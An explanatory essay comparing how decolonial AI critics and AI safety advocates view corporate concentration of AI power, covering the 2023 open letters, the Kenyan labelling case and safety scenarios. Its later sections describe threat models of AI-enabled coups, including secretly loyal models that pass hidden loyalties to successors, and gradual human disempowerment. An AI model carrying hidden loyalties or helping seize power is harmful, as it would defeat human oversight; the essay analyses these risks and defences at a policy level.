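# Shared concern with corporate power between decolonial AI critics and AI safety advocates

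## The two groups and the disputes of 2023

AI safety advocates are people and organisations working to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including loss of human control over it. Decolonial critics analyse AI as a continuation of colonial patterns of extraction, labour and authority over knowledge. The two groups disagree about whether AI could end humanity, but both object to concentration of power, in which a few companies, governments or individuals control AI and what it makes possible.

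Decolonial AI critics and AI safety advocates have rarely campaigned together. Consumer, labour, civil-rights, digital-rights and anti-monopoly organisations (here called accountability groups) have signed most joint letters on AI law since 2023. Some of their members hold decolonial views, but many do not. Much of the distrust between safety advocates and their critics became public between late March and the end of May 2023, when people on both sides published four short texts about who and what to fear.

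### AI safety advocates and decolonial critics

Safety advocates worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. They argue that developers train an AI system to pursue an objective but have no dependable way to make that objective match human interests, or to confirm that it does. While the system is weak, people can correct it or switch it off. Once it exceeds its operators in planning and persuasion, they may be unable to do either, and it would keep pursuing an objective that nobody chose. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the subject, as placing the danger in AI's "competence" rather than in malevolence or consciousness.

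The physicist Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute. The other leading organisation in the events of 2023 was the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, led by Dan Hendrycks. The advocates include the scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Some safety researchers work for the companies that build the technology. For example, Victoria Krakovna, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2023.

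Decolonial critics start from the history of colonial powers, which seized territory, exploited nature and human labour, and controlled the social structures of the people they ruled. Coloniality means the hierarchies of race, labour and knowledge that outlast formal colonial rule. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, take the idea from the sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who held that coloniality works through control of authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. Critics who apply it to AI ask where the data and labour come from, who profits from them, and whose knowledge counts in deciding what the technology is for. In their view, today's technology corporations resemble the metropoles of an empire, with consumers and civic groups at the periphery. Mohamed and colleagues caution that pairs such as metropole and periphery can reduce real lives to a contest of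 "powerful and oppressed".

Other scholars in this line include Paola Ricaurte of the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, and Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who describe the capture of data as a new form of colonialism. This group also has company ties, as Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac both worked at DeepMind when they wrote their paper with Marie-Therese Png of Oxford.

### AI ethics and accountability groups

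"AI ethics" is a wider and looser label than decolonial critique. It covers research on bias, fairness, transparency, working conditions and environmental cost, and much of that research involves no theory of colonialism. The approaches differ in how they treat a case that Mohamed and colleagues discuss, in which American health systems used an algorithm to pick patients for extra care. The algorithm relied on patients' past medical spending, and it turned away African-American patients at a higher rate than white ones. An ethics researcher can document the bias and propose a better measure of need. A decolonial critic will also ask why buyers wanted the algorithm to save money, and how the result continues an older racial order. An anti-monopoly campaigner might ask how many firms sell the software and whether hospitals have any real choice.

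The organisations divide along similar lines, though some overlap. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) belongs to both AI ethics and decolonial critique. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded it and is its executive director, and Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, describes it as an independent organisation doing "community-rooted research". The AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, is an accountability group particularly interested in the dominance of the largest technology firms. Public Citizen, the American consumer organisation that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, is an older type of accountability group. AI Now and Public Citizen can both make their case against dominant companies without a theory of colonialism.

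Press coverage has usually reduced all this to two camps, "ethics" and "safety". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) treats these camps as stereotypes that still influence whether people trust one another. It describes a root difference in how likely each side thinks uncontrollable AI is. People in the safety camp generally expect such systems to become possible if development continues, while people in the ethics camp consider the prospect negligible for the foreseeable future, or impossible. Disputes about urgency, funding and good faith follow from this difference. The paper separately lists several questions on which opinion does not divide neatly between the camps, including whether concentrated power in AI companies is antidemocratic.

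### The pause letter and the reply

The first of the four texts was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It became public a week later, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories. By 5 May it had 27,565. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had just released. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the laboratories would not agree to it. The signatories included Bengio, Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Elon Musk, and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI itself developed AI systems.

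The institute asked whether to let machines spread propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs, whether to develop minds that might replace humans, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. It then wrote, "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It also called for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing capacity, outside audits, watermarks to identify synthetic media, and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

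In the opening lines of the pause letter, the institute appealed to the Asilomar principles, guidelines from a 2017 meeting on AI. Mohamed and colleagues had already criticised those principles in 2020. They accepted that autonomous weapons and the safety of general AI were "critical issues", but complained that the drafters had not considered whose values the principles represented or how unequally benefits and risks would fall. The argument about power therefore predates the pause letter, and Mohamed and colleagues made it without denying the safety problem.

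The much sharper reply of 31 March came from Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. The "parrot" of the title is a program that strings words together by probability, without understanding them. The institute had cited the paper in its first footnote, as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. The four rejected that use of their work. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Tegmark answered that citing a paper means claiming its support for one sentence, not for a whole letter.

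PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists the harms that the four emphasized instead of the institute's: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" for the profit of a handful of entities, the spread of synthetic media, and "the concentration of power in the hands of a few people". They blamed the institute's priorities on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. (Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have since grouped longtermism with related ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL.) They wanted regulation that forces companies to disclose training data and model designs and makes builders answerable for their products' outputs. Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, quotes their conclusion that concern should fall on the "exploitative practices" of companies "who are rapidly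 centralizing power and increasing social inequities".

Both texts object to private power over AI, but the objections differ. The institute objects to who makes the decision, and most fears what those people might build. The four critics counted the concentration of power as a harm in itself, already under way through the taking of data and labour. They also disputed the institute's picture of the future. In its letter, the institute looked forward to a pause that would "give society a chance to adapt". The four critics answered that the race to build larger systems was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", so people could choose more than its speed.

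The two groups differed less on practical measures. Both wanted synthetic media to be identifiable and developers to be legally liable for damage. The institute gave the laboratories a larger role, proposing that they and independent experts jointly write shared safety protocols during the pause. It also acknowledged "the concentration of economic power" as a present harm in an FAQ that Fox Business quotes.

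Despite their common ground, the two groups cooperated little in the years that followed, partly because the critics distrusted the institute behind the letter as well as the letter's claims. Mitchell said that the letter's account of AI benefited the institute's own supporters, and Musk's foundation had been the institute's largest listed donor in 2021. The criticism from Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, was closer to competition policy. She said that Google and Microsoft were poised to dominate the American market and, in an early form of the distraction claim, that talk of hypothetical long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

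The critics were partly wrong about who had signed the pause letter. Struckman and Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not foresee an apocalypse. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told them he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Struckman and Kupiec grouped the indirect effects that worried their respondents under four headings, including "AI Colonialism" and "Power Concentration". Their sample is too small and self-selected to represent the tens of thousands of signatories, but it does show that signing the letter did not prove that someone expected extinction or was indifferent to the issues decolonial critics raise.

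### The digital-justice letter and the extinction statement

At the start of May, Hinton left Google and began to warn publicly about digital intelligence. The same week, the White House met with the heads of Google and Microsoft and the makers of ChatGPT to discuss responsible development. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) gives this meeting as background to the open letter that followed. Sixteen women and non-binary people published that letter, Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023), on 8 May, writing as members of the "global majority", a term for the people of colour who make up most of the world's population.

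The sixteen signatories wrote about whose warnings get a hearing. By their account, Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existential" than his own. They refused to accept that "only wealthy white men get to decide what constitutes an existential threat". They argued that the risk is already existential for a refugee who loses the right to asylum because of racism in border management, or for someone whom a biased system cuts off from financial services. Safety advocates use the word for threats to the survival of the species, whereas the signatories applied it to the survival of particular people and communities. They also criticized "powerful tech barons" and former executives who turn activist after profiting from systems that entrenched their companies "atop the global economy". They proposed no law, but asked journalists and policymakers to consult them and, above all,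 to seek guidance from the communities that the technology harms most.

Of the four texts, this one comes closest to decolonial critique, though even its signatories are mixed. Ricaurte signed as a co-founder of Tierra Común, a network concerned with data colonialism, Joana Varon as founder of Coding Rights, a Brazilian feminist organisation, and Gebru for DAIR. Jessica González, co-chief executive of the American media-reform group Free Press, and Libby Liu of Whistleblower Aid also signed, but their organisations are accountability groups.

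Three weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 initial signatories. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark signed, as they had in March. The new signatories included the heads of AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Fortune (2023) noted that day that Altman had faulted the March letter for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed. The new statement did not call for a pause or repeat the letter's line about unelected tech leaders, and nothing in it would have constrained the executives who signed it.

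This looked like confirmation to the critics. Bender wrote that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website of the teaching organisation fast.ai, makes a more careful argument about power. It argues that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from people who use their control of it to accumulate power and wealth, and that the industry leaders on the list were best placed to do so.

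The Center for AI Safety remained open to working with its critics, however. A week later, in its *AI Safety Newsletter*, it endorsed two proposals from the AI Now Institute, legal liability for developers and a human power to override automated decisions, and said it hoped to build "a broad coalition". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, had objected in March to the way the pause letter used her research, but by the end of May she had signed the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023).

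Gebru has not changed her position. In an October interview, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she described claims of existential risk as overblown and said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning regulation shaped to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. She accused Altman, Amodei and Musk of lobbying for "self-policing" to escape liability under existing law. Musk had signed a 2023 letter that demanded outside auditors, new regulators and liability for harm.

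## How decolonial critics explain the concentration of AI power

Decolonial critics explain concentrated power in AI by tracing where its inputs come from and where the profits go. AI companies need minerals for hardware, and land, electricity and water for data centres. They also need text and images for training models, and people to label that material. They draw these inputs from many countries, often from people who cannot bargain over the terms. Ownership and most of the profit stay with a few firms, mainly American ones, which can then afford more inputs than anyone else. The same firms also spread their assumptions about what counts as knowledge through their products.

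Campaign groups have taken up this account. *ReGen AI*, a statement that the Indian organisation IT for Change drew from a conference it convened in late 2025, calls for "just, humane, and decolonial futures". It objects to precarious and invisible work, the concentration of value from data, knowledge extraction and ecological harm.

### Muldoon and Wu's three arguments

Muldoon and Wu (2023) set out the theory behind this account in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*. The "colonial matrix of power" is Quijano's name for the system that links the four kinds of control he identifies in coloniality. Quijano argues that colonisers used supposed biological differences to divide up work. They reserved wages and administrative posts for white people and forced others into slavery or serfdom, while the profits went to Western Europe. Muldoon and Wu apply the parts of the matrix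 that concern the economy and knowledge to AI, and make three arguments.

Muldoon and Wu argue that AI's supply chain is colonial. Its hardware depends on cobalt, lithium, tantalum and rare earths, and about 60% of the world's tantalum comes from Africa. Mining has polluted water in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the people closest to the minerals often earn the least from them. Muldoon and Wu also report some resistance to this pattern, such as Mexico's decision to bar private companies from mining its lithium.

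They argue that the industry has an international division of labour much like the one Quijano described. Secure, well-paid software jobs cluster in a few Western cities, while companies send labelling, data entry, assembly and mining to poorer countries. Outside the United States, the largest groups of people doing small paid tasks on online platforms are in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia and the Philippines. Many have no employment contract and are paid per task. This work is a large part of making AI. Muldoon and Wu cite research from 2020 that attributes more than 80% of the time in most machine-learning projects to preparing data.

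The last argument, about knowledge, is that developers present their models as general and objective although the training data come disproportionately from a few countries. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs widely used to train image recognition, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Muldoon and Wu think that filtering a dataset or adding to it does not solve the deeper problem, because the same small group still chooses the categories and decides what a good answer looks like.

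### What other critics add

Mohamed, Png and Isaac add that regulation can itself move power and assets to a minority, which they call "algorithmic dispossession". They point to a review of AI ethics guidelines that found Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia under-represented among the drafters. Weak regulation can also attract companies, as low wages do. Mohamed and colleagues say the British firm Cambridge Analytica tested its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017 partly because both countries had weaker data-protection law than Britain. Exporting practices that would be unacceptable or illegal at home is called "ethics dumping".

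In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that corporations now play the role colonial governments once did. She objects to talk of a "data rich continent" that companies can "mine", because it treats people as raw material. African lenders, for example, judge borrowers by their phone's browsing history and location, and people who need a loan can hardly refuse to share this data. In 2016, Facebook announced that it was mapping the population of most of Africa. Birhane argues that the company gave itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge about that population.

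Birhane also describes how dependence on foreign technology sustains itself. She quotes an estimate that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, which leaves local developers to write add-ons for foreign packages. Foreign ownership of internet cables adds to this dependence. According to the Mozilla Foundation, two undersea projects give Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, ownership of infrastructure that carries up to 95% of Africa's internet traffic. Birhane objects to the business model rather than to AI itself, including Western AI, and she praises a Kenyan researcher's system for spotting disease in cassava plants.

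Couldry and Mejias, in their 2019 book *The Costs of Connection*, extend the argument to rich countries. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, summarises the four components they find in historical colonialism: the appropriation of resources, unequal social relations that secure it, an unequal division of the gains, and an ideology that justifies all this. Couldry and Mejias find the same four in how platforms collect data. In their account, companies treat social life anywhere as a resource that is "just there", so a user in Chicago is also a source of raw material, and the winners are technology elites in both the United States and China. Muldoon and Wu, by contrast, describe value flowing from poorer countries to Western companies. They also cite Mumford's objection that theories of data colonialism neglect a central decolonial concern, the false claim that European knowledge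 is universal.

The Decolonial AI Manyfesto, a collective statement, calls for historically marginalised groups to "decide and build their own dignified socio-technical futures". Sabelo Mhlambi, one of its drafters, explains the reasoning in Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022). After African countries became independent, foreign companies kept extracting their resources and selling finished goods back to them, so the most valuable stages of production stayed abroad. Mhlambi thinks AI repeats this pattern with data. He thinks the power lies at the start of the process, when engineers choose which problem to solve and investors choose whom to fund, and better data would not change those choices.

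The journalist Karen Hao brought these ideas to a wider public in *Empire of AI* (2025). She told The Intercept (2026) that she first set out to write about parallels between the AI industry and colonialism, and only later settled on OpenAI as the subject. In an interview with the Indian magazine Lounge, she credited the work of Mohamed and colleagues and of Couldry and Mejias. She listed the parallels for the Turkish news site Bianet: land for data centres, people's data, labour, and knowledge production, which companies monopolise by hiring most of the leading researchers. She also reports on Chile, where data centres threaten scarce water, according to the Machine Learning Times.

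Hao's main addition to the theory is rivalry. She told Tech Policy Press that each company is its own empire and justifies its growth by pointing to the danger of a worse one, as the British did with the Dutch and the French with the British. In The Diplomat (2025), she said that AI companies often cast China as the "evil empire" for the same purpose. The companies also claim a civilising mission to bring progress to everyone. If she is right, even sincere warnings about what a less responsible developer might do can help to concentrate power.

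### Labelling toxic text in Kenya

OpenAI's use of Kenyan data labelers shows most of the chain. The company had trained GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, and the model sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. To make a chatbot it could sell, OpenAI needed a filter, and it needed people to read and label examples of abuse to train that filter. From November 2021 it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with staff in Nairobi. Perrigo (2023) described the arrangement in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME article based on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

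OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. The labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Three of the four labellers interviewed said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, including descriptions of child abuse and torture. All four described lasting mental harm. Sama disputed much of this. It put the quota at 70 passages and the pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, and said the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

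OpenAI gained the most. It built the filter into ChatGPT and by January 2023 was reportedly negotiating with investors at a $29 billion valuation. Sama kept what was left of its fee after costs. The workers received wages and a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, but no stake in the product.

OpenAI also decided what the filter was for and what material it needed. Sama set the pay and arranged the counselling, and OpenAI said it had imposed no productivity targets, so each company could refer complaints to the other. The workers had little say even over how the job ended. In February 2022, Sama cancelled the contracts eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories, which OpenAI called a miscommunication. Managers told staff the reason was bad publicity over Sama's work for Facebook. One labeller said the work had been "a way to provide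 for our families." Most of the three dozen labellers moved to lower-paid work, and some lost their jobs.

This case is better evidence about who shares in the gains than about how OpenAI became dominant. The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total. Paying ten times as much would have added a trivial cost compared with the $10 billion that Microsoft was then considering investing. Cheap labour matters more across the industry, but low wages alone did not keep smaller competitors out. One forecast that Muldoon and Wu cite had the market for outsourced labelling passing $1 billion by 2023.

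Workers have since tried to gain some bargaining power. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Perrigo's earlier article on Facebook's content moderators in Nairobi led to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful vote to form a union.

### AI Now's competition argument

The AI Now Institute's explanation for why AI has so few owners starts with market structure. *Artificial Power* (2025) repeats the institute's claim from two years earlier that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". Around 2012, it became clear that existing algorithms performed much better with more data and computing capacity. The largest technology companies already had both, along with the money to hire scarce specialists and the products through which to sell the results. Newer developers came to depend on them. Microsoft backs OpenAI, for instance, and Amazon and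 Google back Anthropic. The largest firms also profit from renting cloud computing capacity to other developers.

This is an argument about competition, based on barriers to entry, control of supplies that rivals need, and the purchase of competitors. It would apply equally in a country with no colonial past. The institute therefore welcomes the antitrust case in which the American government proved that Google held an illegal monopoly in search.

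Parts of *Artificial Power* go further than competition policy. AI Now says that employers and immigration authorities use AI on people who cannot opt out, and that the industry relies on "the extraction of expertise and value from all corners of society". AI Now wants the public to reject the present course of large-scale AI, so having more companies follow that course would not be enough. A decolonial critic could endorse all of this, but would add a history of how some countries and peoples became the usual sources of that value.

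Breaking up the largest AI companies would probably not end the practices that decolonial critics object to. If a hundred developers of similar size took their place, the new firms would probably still send labelling to places with low wages. Sama already had Google, Meta and Microsoft as clients when its OpenAI team was earning under $2 an hour. A hundred developers could copy people's writing without permission as easily as five, and their data centres would still need land and water. If they all hired from the same universities and trained on the same data, they would reproduce much the same idea of knowledge. Hao's comparison with empires supports this view, since fierce competition between European empires did not make their colonies freer.

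Other parts of the account would weaken, because Nigerian businesses would have more suppliers to choose from, no company could set terms for a whole continent, and small developers might find investors more easily. The colonial argument therefore explains well whose labour and data the industry uses and who bears the costs, but it needs an argument like AI Now's to explain why so few companies own so much of the industry. Decolonial writers draw on such arguments. Muldoon and Wu mention the capital, private datasets and specialised chips that only large companies can afford, and Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, lists "infrastructural and regulatory monopolies" among the concerns of practitioners and scholars in the global South.

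### Whether "colonial" is an analogy or a cause

Critics use the word "colonial" both as a comparison and as an explanation. Birhane writes that the practices of technology monopolies "share common characteristics" with traditional colonialism, and Hao speaks of parallels. Such comparisons can be illuminating despite large differences, and Birhane contrasts the brute force of the old empires with the subtler methods of the new ones. Muldoon and Wu make the stronger claim that present imbalances are "inextricably linked to the continuities of historical colonialism". Mollema likewise treats colonialism as an "explanatory mechanism".

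The causal version requires that colonial rule helped make some countries poor and their labour protections weak, and that companies send work to those countries for that reason. Mohamed and colleagues cite research that connects present economic inequality to past colonial activity, and other work on how colonial history affects the enforcement of labour law. The Kenyan case fits the second requirement. British rule is also the main reason so many Kenyans read English, which mattered because the job was labelling English text.

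However, colonial history does not determine a country's place in the chain. Taiwan and South Korea, both Japanese colonies until 1945, now refine and assemble much of the electronics. China suffered under European powers and still has some of the most polluting rare-earth mines, but Muldoon and Wu acknowledge that it is also expanding abroad and aims to lead in AI. Companies will also use labellers from wherever labour is cheap, and Mohamed and colleagues mention that some are prisoners.

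Decolonial thinkers also disagree about what drove colonialism. Mhlambi says that it "was never about race or domination per se" and that racism arose later to justify economic greed. If so, colonialism and the AI industry both result from the same search for profit, and capitalism might explain most of what critics use colonialism to explain. Race has a more basic role in Quijano's theory, as the principle colonisers used to decide who did which work.

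The claim that colonialism caused today's concentration of AI power is strongest as an explanation of where low-paid work is done and why the rules that might protect workers are weak. It is much weaker as an explanation of who owns the models. "Colonial" is mainly an analogy when applied to the taking of data, which also happens to Americans and Europeans.

### Gebru's federation of small models

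Decolonial critics differ on remedies. Mhlambi mentions rule changes, breaking up corporations, and even an African refusal to deal with large foreign companies. He also describes Masakhane, a network in which African researchers build language technology for African languages instead of waiting for Google or Microsoft to do it.

Gebru (2026), in *Frugal AI*, proposes this kind of work for the whole field. In an interview that AI Now helped publish before that year's AI summit in India, she rejects "one giant model for everything". She argues that developers cannot make such a model safe because nobody has defined its task. She prefers small models, each built for a particular purpose by people who know the setting and choose the data carefully. Her objection would also apply to a cheaper chatbot, and she faults the Chinese developer DeepSeek for staying with large language models despite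 having fewer resources.

Her main example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that collects speech recordings to revive the Māori language. When an American company asked to license the data, Te Hiku refused, because everything it does has to serve the Māori people first. It had more bargaining power than most sources of training data because it had gathered the recordings itself, with the speakers' willing help.

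Gebru also works with Lesan, which covers Ethiopian languages, and Ghana NLP, which covers Ghanaian ones. She says small groups like these face similar pressures. When Meta announced a single model to translate 200 languages, 55 of them African, potential investors told some of the groups to close, and potential customers told them to come back with more languages. By her account, people at OpenAI and elsewhere warned the groups that they would soon be out of business and would do better to sell their data for "peanuts". Gebru is reporting what the groups told her, but her examples show how a large company can discourage competitors before its own product has proved better.

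She proposes a federation in which the groups would share data and offer customers a single software interface. A client who needs both Ghanaian and Ethiopian languages could then get them in one place. Each group would keep control of its own language, and none would have to pretend to serve the whole continent.

The federation would also need computing capacity that does not come from Amazon or Google. Gebru's institute, DAIR, is building its own computing cluster, which it hopes to share with similar organisations. It calculates that spending $400,000 once would replace cloud services that cost almost $2 million a year. Electricity, repairs and staff would reduce the saving, but it would still be considerable if the members kept the machines busy. $400,000 is far too little to build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and Gebru does not want the federation to build one.

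## How safety advocates explain it, and where the two accounts agree

Safety advocates are most concerned with the frontier models that Gebru does not want to build. They expect AI to take over more and more human work, including that of soldiers, officials and AI researchers, and they ask who would then be in control. They describe three routes to concentrated power. Competition can reward speed over caution until few developers are left, a small group can use AI to seize control, and institutions can gradually stop depending on people.

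### Competition that rewards speed

Suppose several companies believe that whoever builds the most capable AI first will take most of the market. Testing a model thoroughly takes time, so a careful company releases later and may lose customers and investors to a careless one. All the companies might prefer a slower pace, but one that slows down alone falls behind. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who signed the pause letter, described this problem to Struckman and Kupiec, saying that the companies were "not actively interested in destroying the world" but did not trust one another to stop. Tegmark calls this kind of pressure "Moloch", after the monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

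This haste also leads to concentration, because few organisations can afford to keep up. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Universities, public laboratories and most governments cannot compete with private spending on that scale.

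In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar explains how a company's lead in AI might widen by itself. Once AI can do AI research, each improved model helps to build the next, a process safety advocates call an intelligence explosion. A developer only months ahead could then gain a lead that nobody else can close. Hadshar accepts that the process might stall, in which case competitors would catch up.

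Governments can speed the process up. In a fictional scenario in the profile, an American company called Apex AI automates its research in 2029, with Chinese competitors a few months behind. The government responds by putting all American AI development under one council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States, and his proposal fails. By 2035 the executives steer most of the important decisions through the advice their systems give, without needing to seize power openly. Hadshar offers the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast. It matches Hao's point that AI companies use the threat of a worse empire to justify their own growth.

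The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, also links the AI race to concentrated power. Rodriguez and Cox summarise its scenario *AI 2027* as ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In 2026 the group proposed slower AI development, with more companies in more countries at the frontier. Axios' *First look* lists concentrated power among the dangers the group hopes to reduce.

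The race argument can also be used to defend concentration. A sole developer would have no competitor to hurry it, and fewer people would have access to systems that could help someone make a biological weapon. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation and international agreements could manage the same risks, and that the struggle to become the sole developer would itself encourage reckless bets. But it remains unsure whether concentration would make other AI risks better or worse overall. Safety advocates therefore have a reason to tolerate some concentration, and decolonial critics do not share that reason.

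### Seizing power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how people could use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do these jobs, a leader could replace the people who might refuse with systems that obey.

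The authors identify three ways for this to happen:

- A head of state or another leader could openly require AI systems to be loyal to that leader instead of to the law. The danger is greatest in the armed forces.
- Someone at a developer could train a system to serve a person or small group in secret. If the company then used that system to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on, and governments might buy the results without knowing.
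- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves, and use them to plan, persuade or break into other computers on a scale that nobody else could match.

These methods can work together. A company with a large lead in hacking, for example, might take over or disable an army's AI systems without having built them. 80,000 Hours adds that the force does not need to be large. A few battalions have sometimes carried out successful coups because the rest of the army decided not to intervene.

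Government officials are as much a concern here as company executives. If officials supervise AI companies more closely, an executive will find it harder to seize power, but an official may find it easier. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want to divide control. They propose training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, having independent auditors search for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. Most of these measures would not change who owns the industry, and a country could adopt all of them and still have only three AI companies.

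The argument depends on AI systems that can reliably replace soldiers and officials, and on people giving those systems real authority. Coups are very rare in mature democracies, and armies have strong reasons to test their weapons. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a race with a foreign power could weaken that caution, and that tests might miss a well-hidden loyalty. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that a human coup would also make an AI takeover more likely, because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to keep it in check.

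### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could be disempowered without anyone plotting it. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions need human work and thought. For example, a government that wants tax revenue needs a population healthy and educated enough to earn money.

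AI could weaken both kinds of influence. If machines do a job better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that does not. States face similar pressure from other states. As people contribute less, they have less income to spend and less to withhold. Institutions already have incentives that harm people, such as profiting from addictive products, and AI may help them follow those incentives more effectively.

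The changes then reinforce one another. Companies that have grown rich through automation can lobby for laws that let them automate more, and AI-made media can make this seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues think this could continue until people can no longer control resources or change the outcome, and perhaps cannot get food and shelter. They count that as an existential catastrophe, even if no AI system rebels.

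They compare governments in this position to rentier states, which live on income from oil or another resource and so depend less on their taxpayers. Such states often provide services but have less reason to listen to their citizens. Norway, however, has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Many countries would also have strong institutions when AI revenue arrived. But Norway still needs people to staff its ministries and army, and a government with sufficiently capable AI might not.

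In this account, power does not necessarily end up with a few people. Owners and presidents face competition too, and those who insist on making their own decisions may lose to those who let AI decide. Rule by a small elite could therefore be a stage on the way to a society that no human controls. This is an important difference from *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which someone ends up in control.

The remedies differ as well. An audit for secret loyalties would achieve little, because the AI systems may be doing what their owners ask. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have over important institutions, reserving some decisions for humans, taxing the revenue that AI generates, and making democratic processes faster and more representative. They admit the problem needs much more research.

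*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. The objection is a good one for the early stages, when workers who are losing their jobs can still vote and many can still strike, so they might force a government to slow automation down. It is less convincing later, when they would have less labour to withhold, or if their government believed that a foreign rival would keep automating anyway.

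### The check on rulers

Davidson and his co-authors agree with Kulveit and colleagues that rulers have always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, and that this has limited what rulers can do. AI could remove the limit without anyone repealing a law. Elections and courts might continue, but the people who enforce their decisions, or who strike when a government ignores them, would no longer be necessary. 80,000 Hours says that once all economic and military activity is automated, "strikes and uprisings won't have any bite".

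Decolonial critics have reason to question how well this check has worked. Colonial governments depended on local soldiers, clerks and labourers, yet ruled them without their consent for generations. Because of this dependence, strikes and boycotts could eventually make a colony expensive to govern, but the protection this gave people was slow and unequal. The Kenyan labellers had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because OpenAI needed someone to do the work but not those particular workers.

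These examples qualify the safety argument but don't refute it. The people in them could win little even though their labour was necessary, and people whose labour is unnecessary would presumably win less. 80,000 Hours makes nearly the same comparison, warning that opponents of an AI-powered regime might have less power than "historically disenfranchised groups" had. Safety advocates fear that almost everyone could end up in a position many colonised people have already experienced, with even fewer ways to escape it.

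### What the signatories said in 2023

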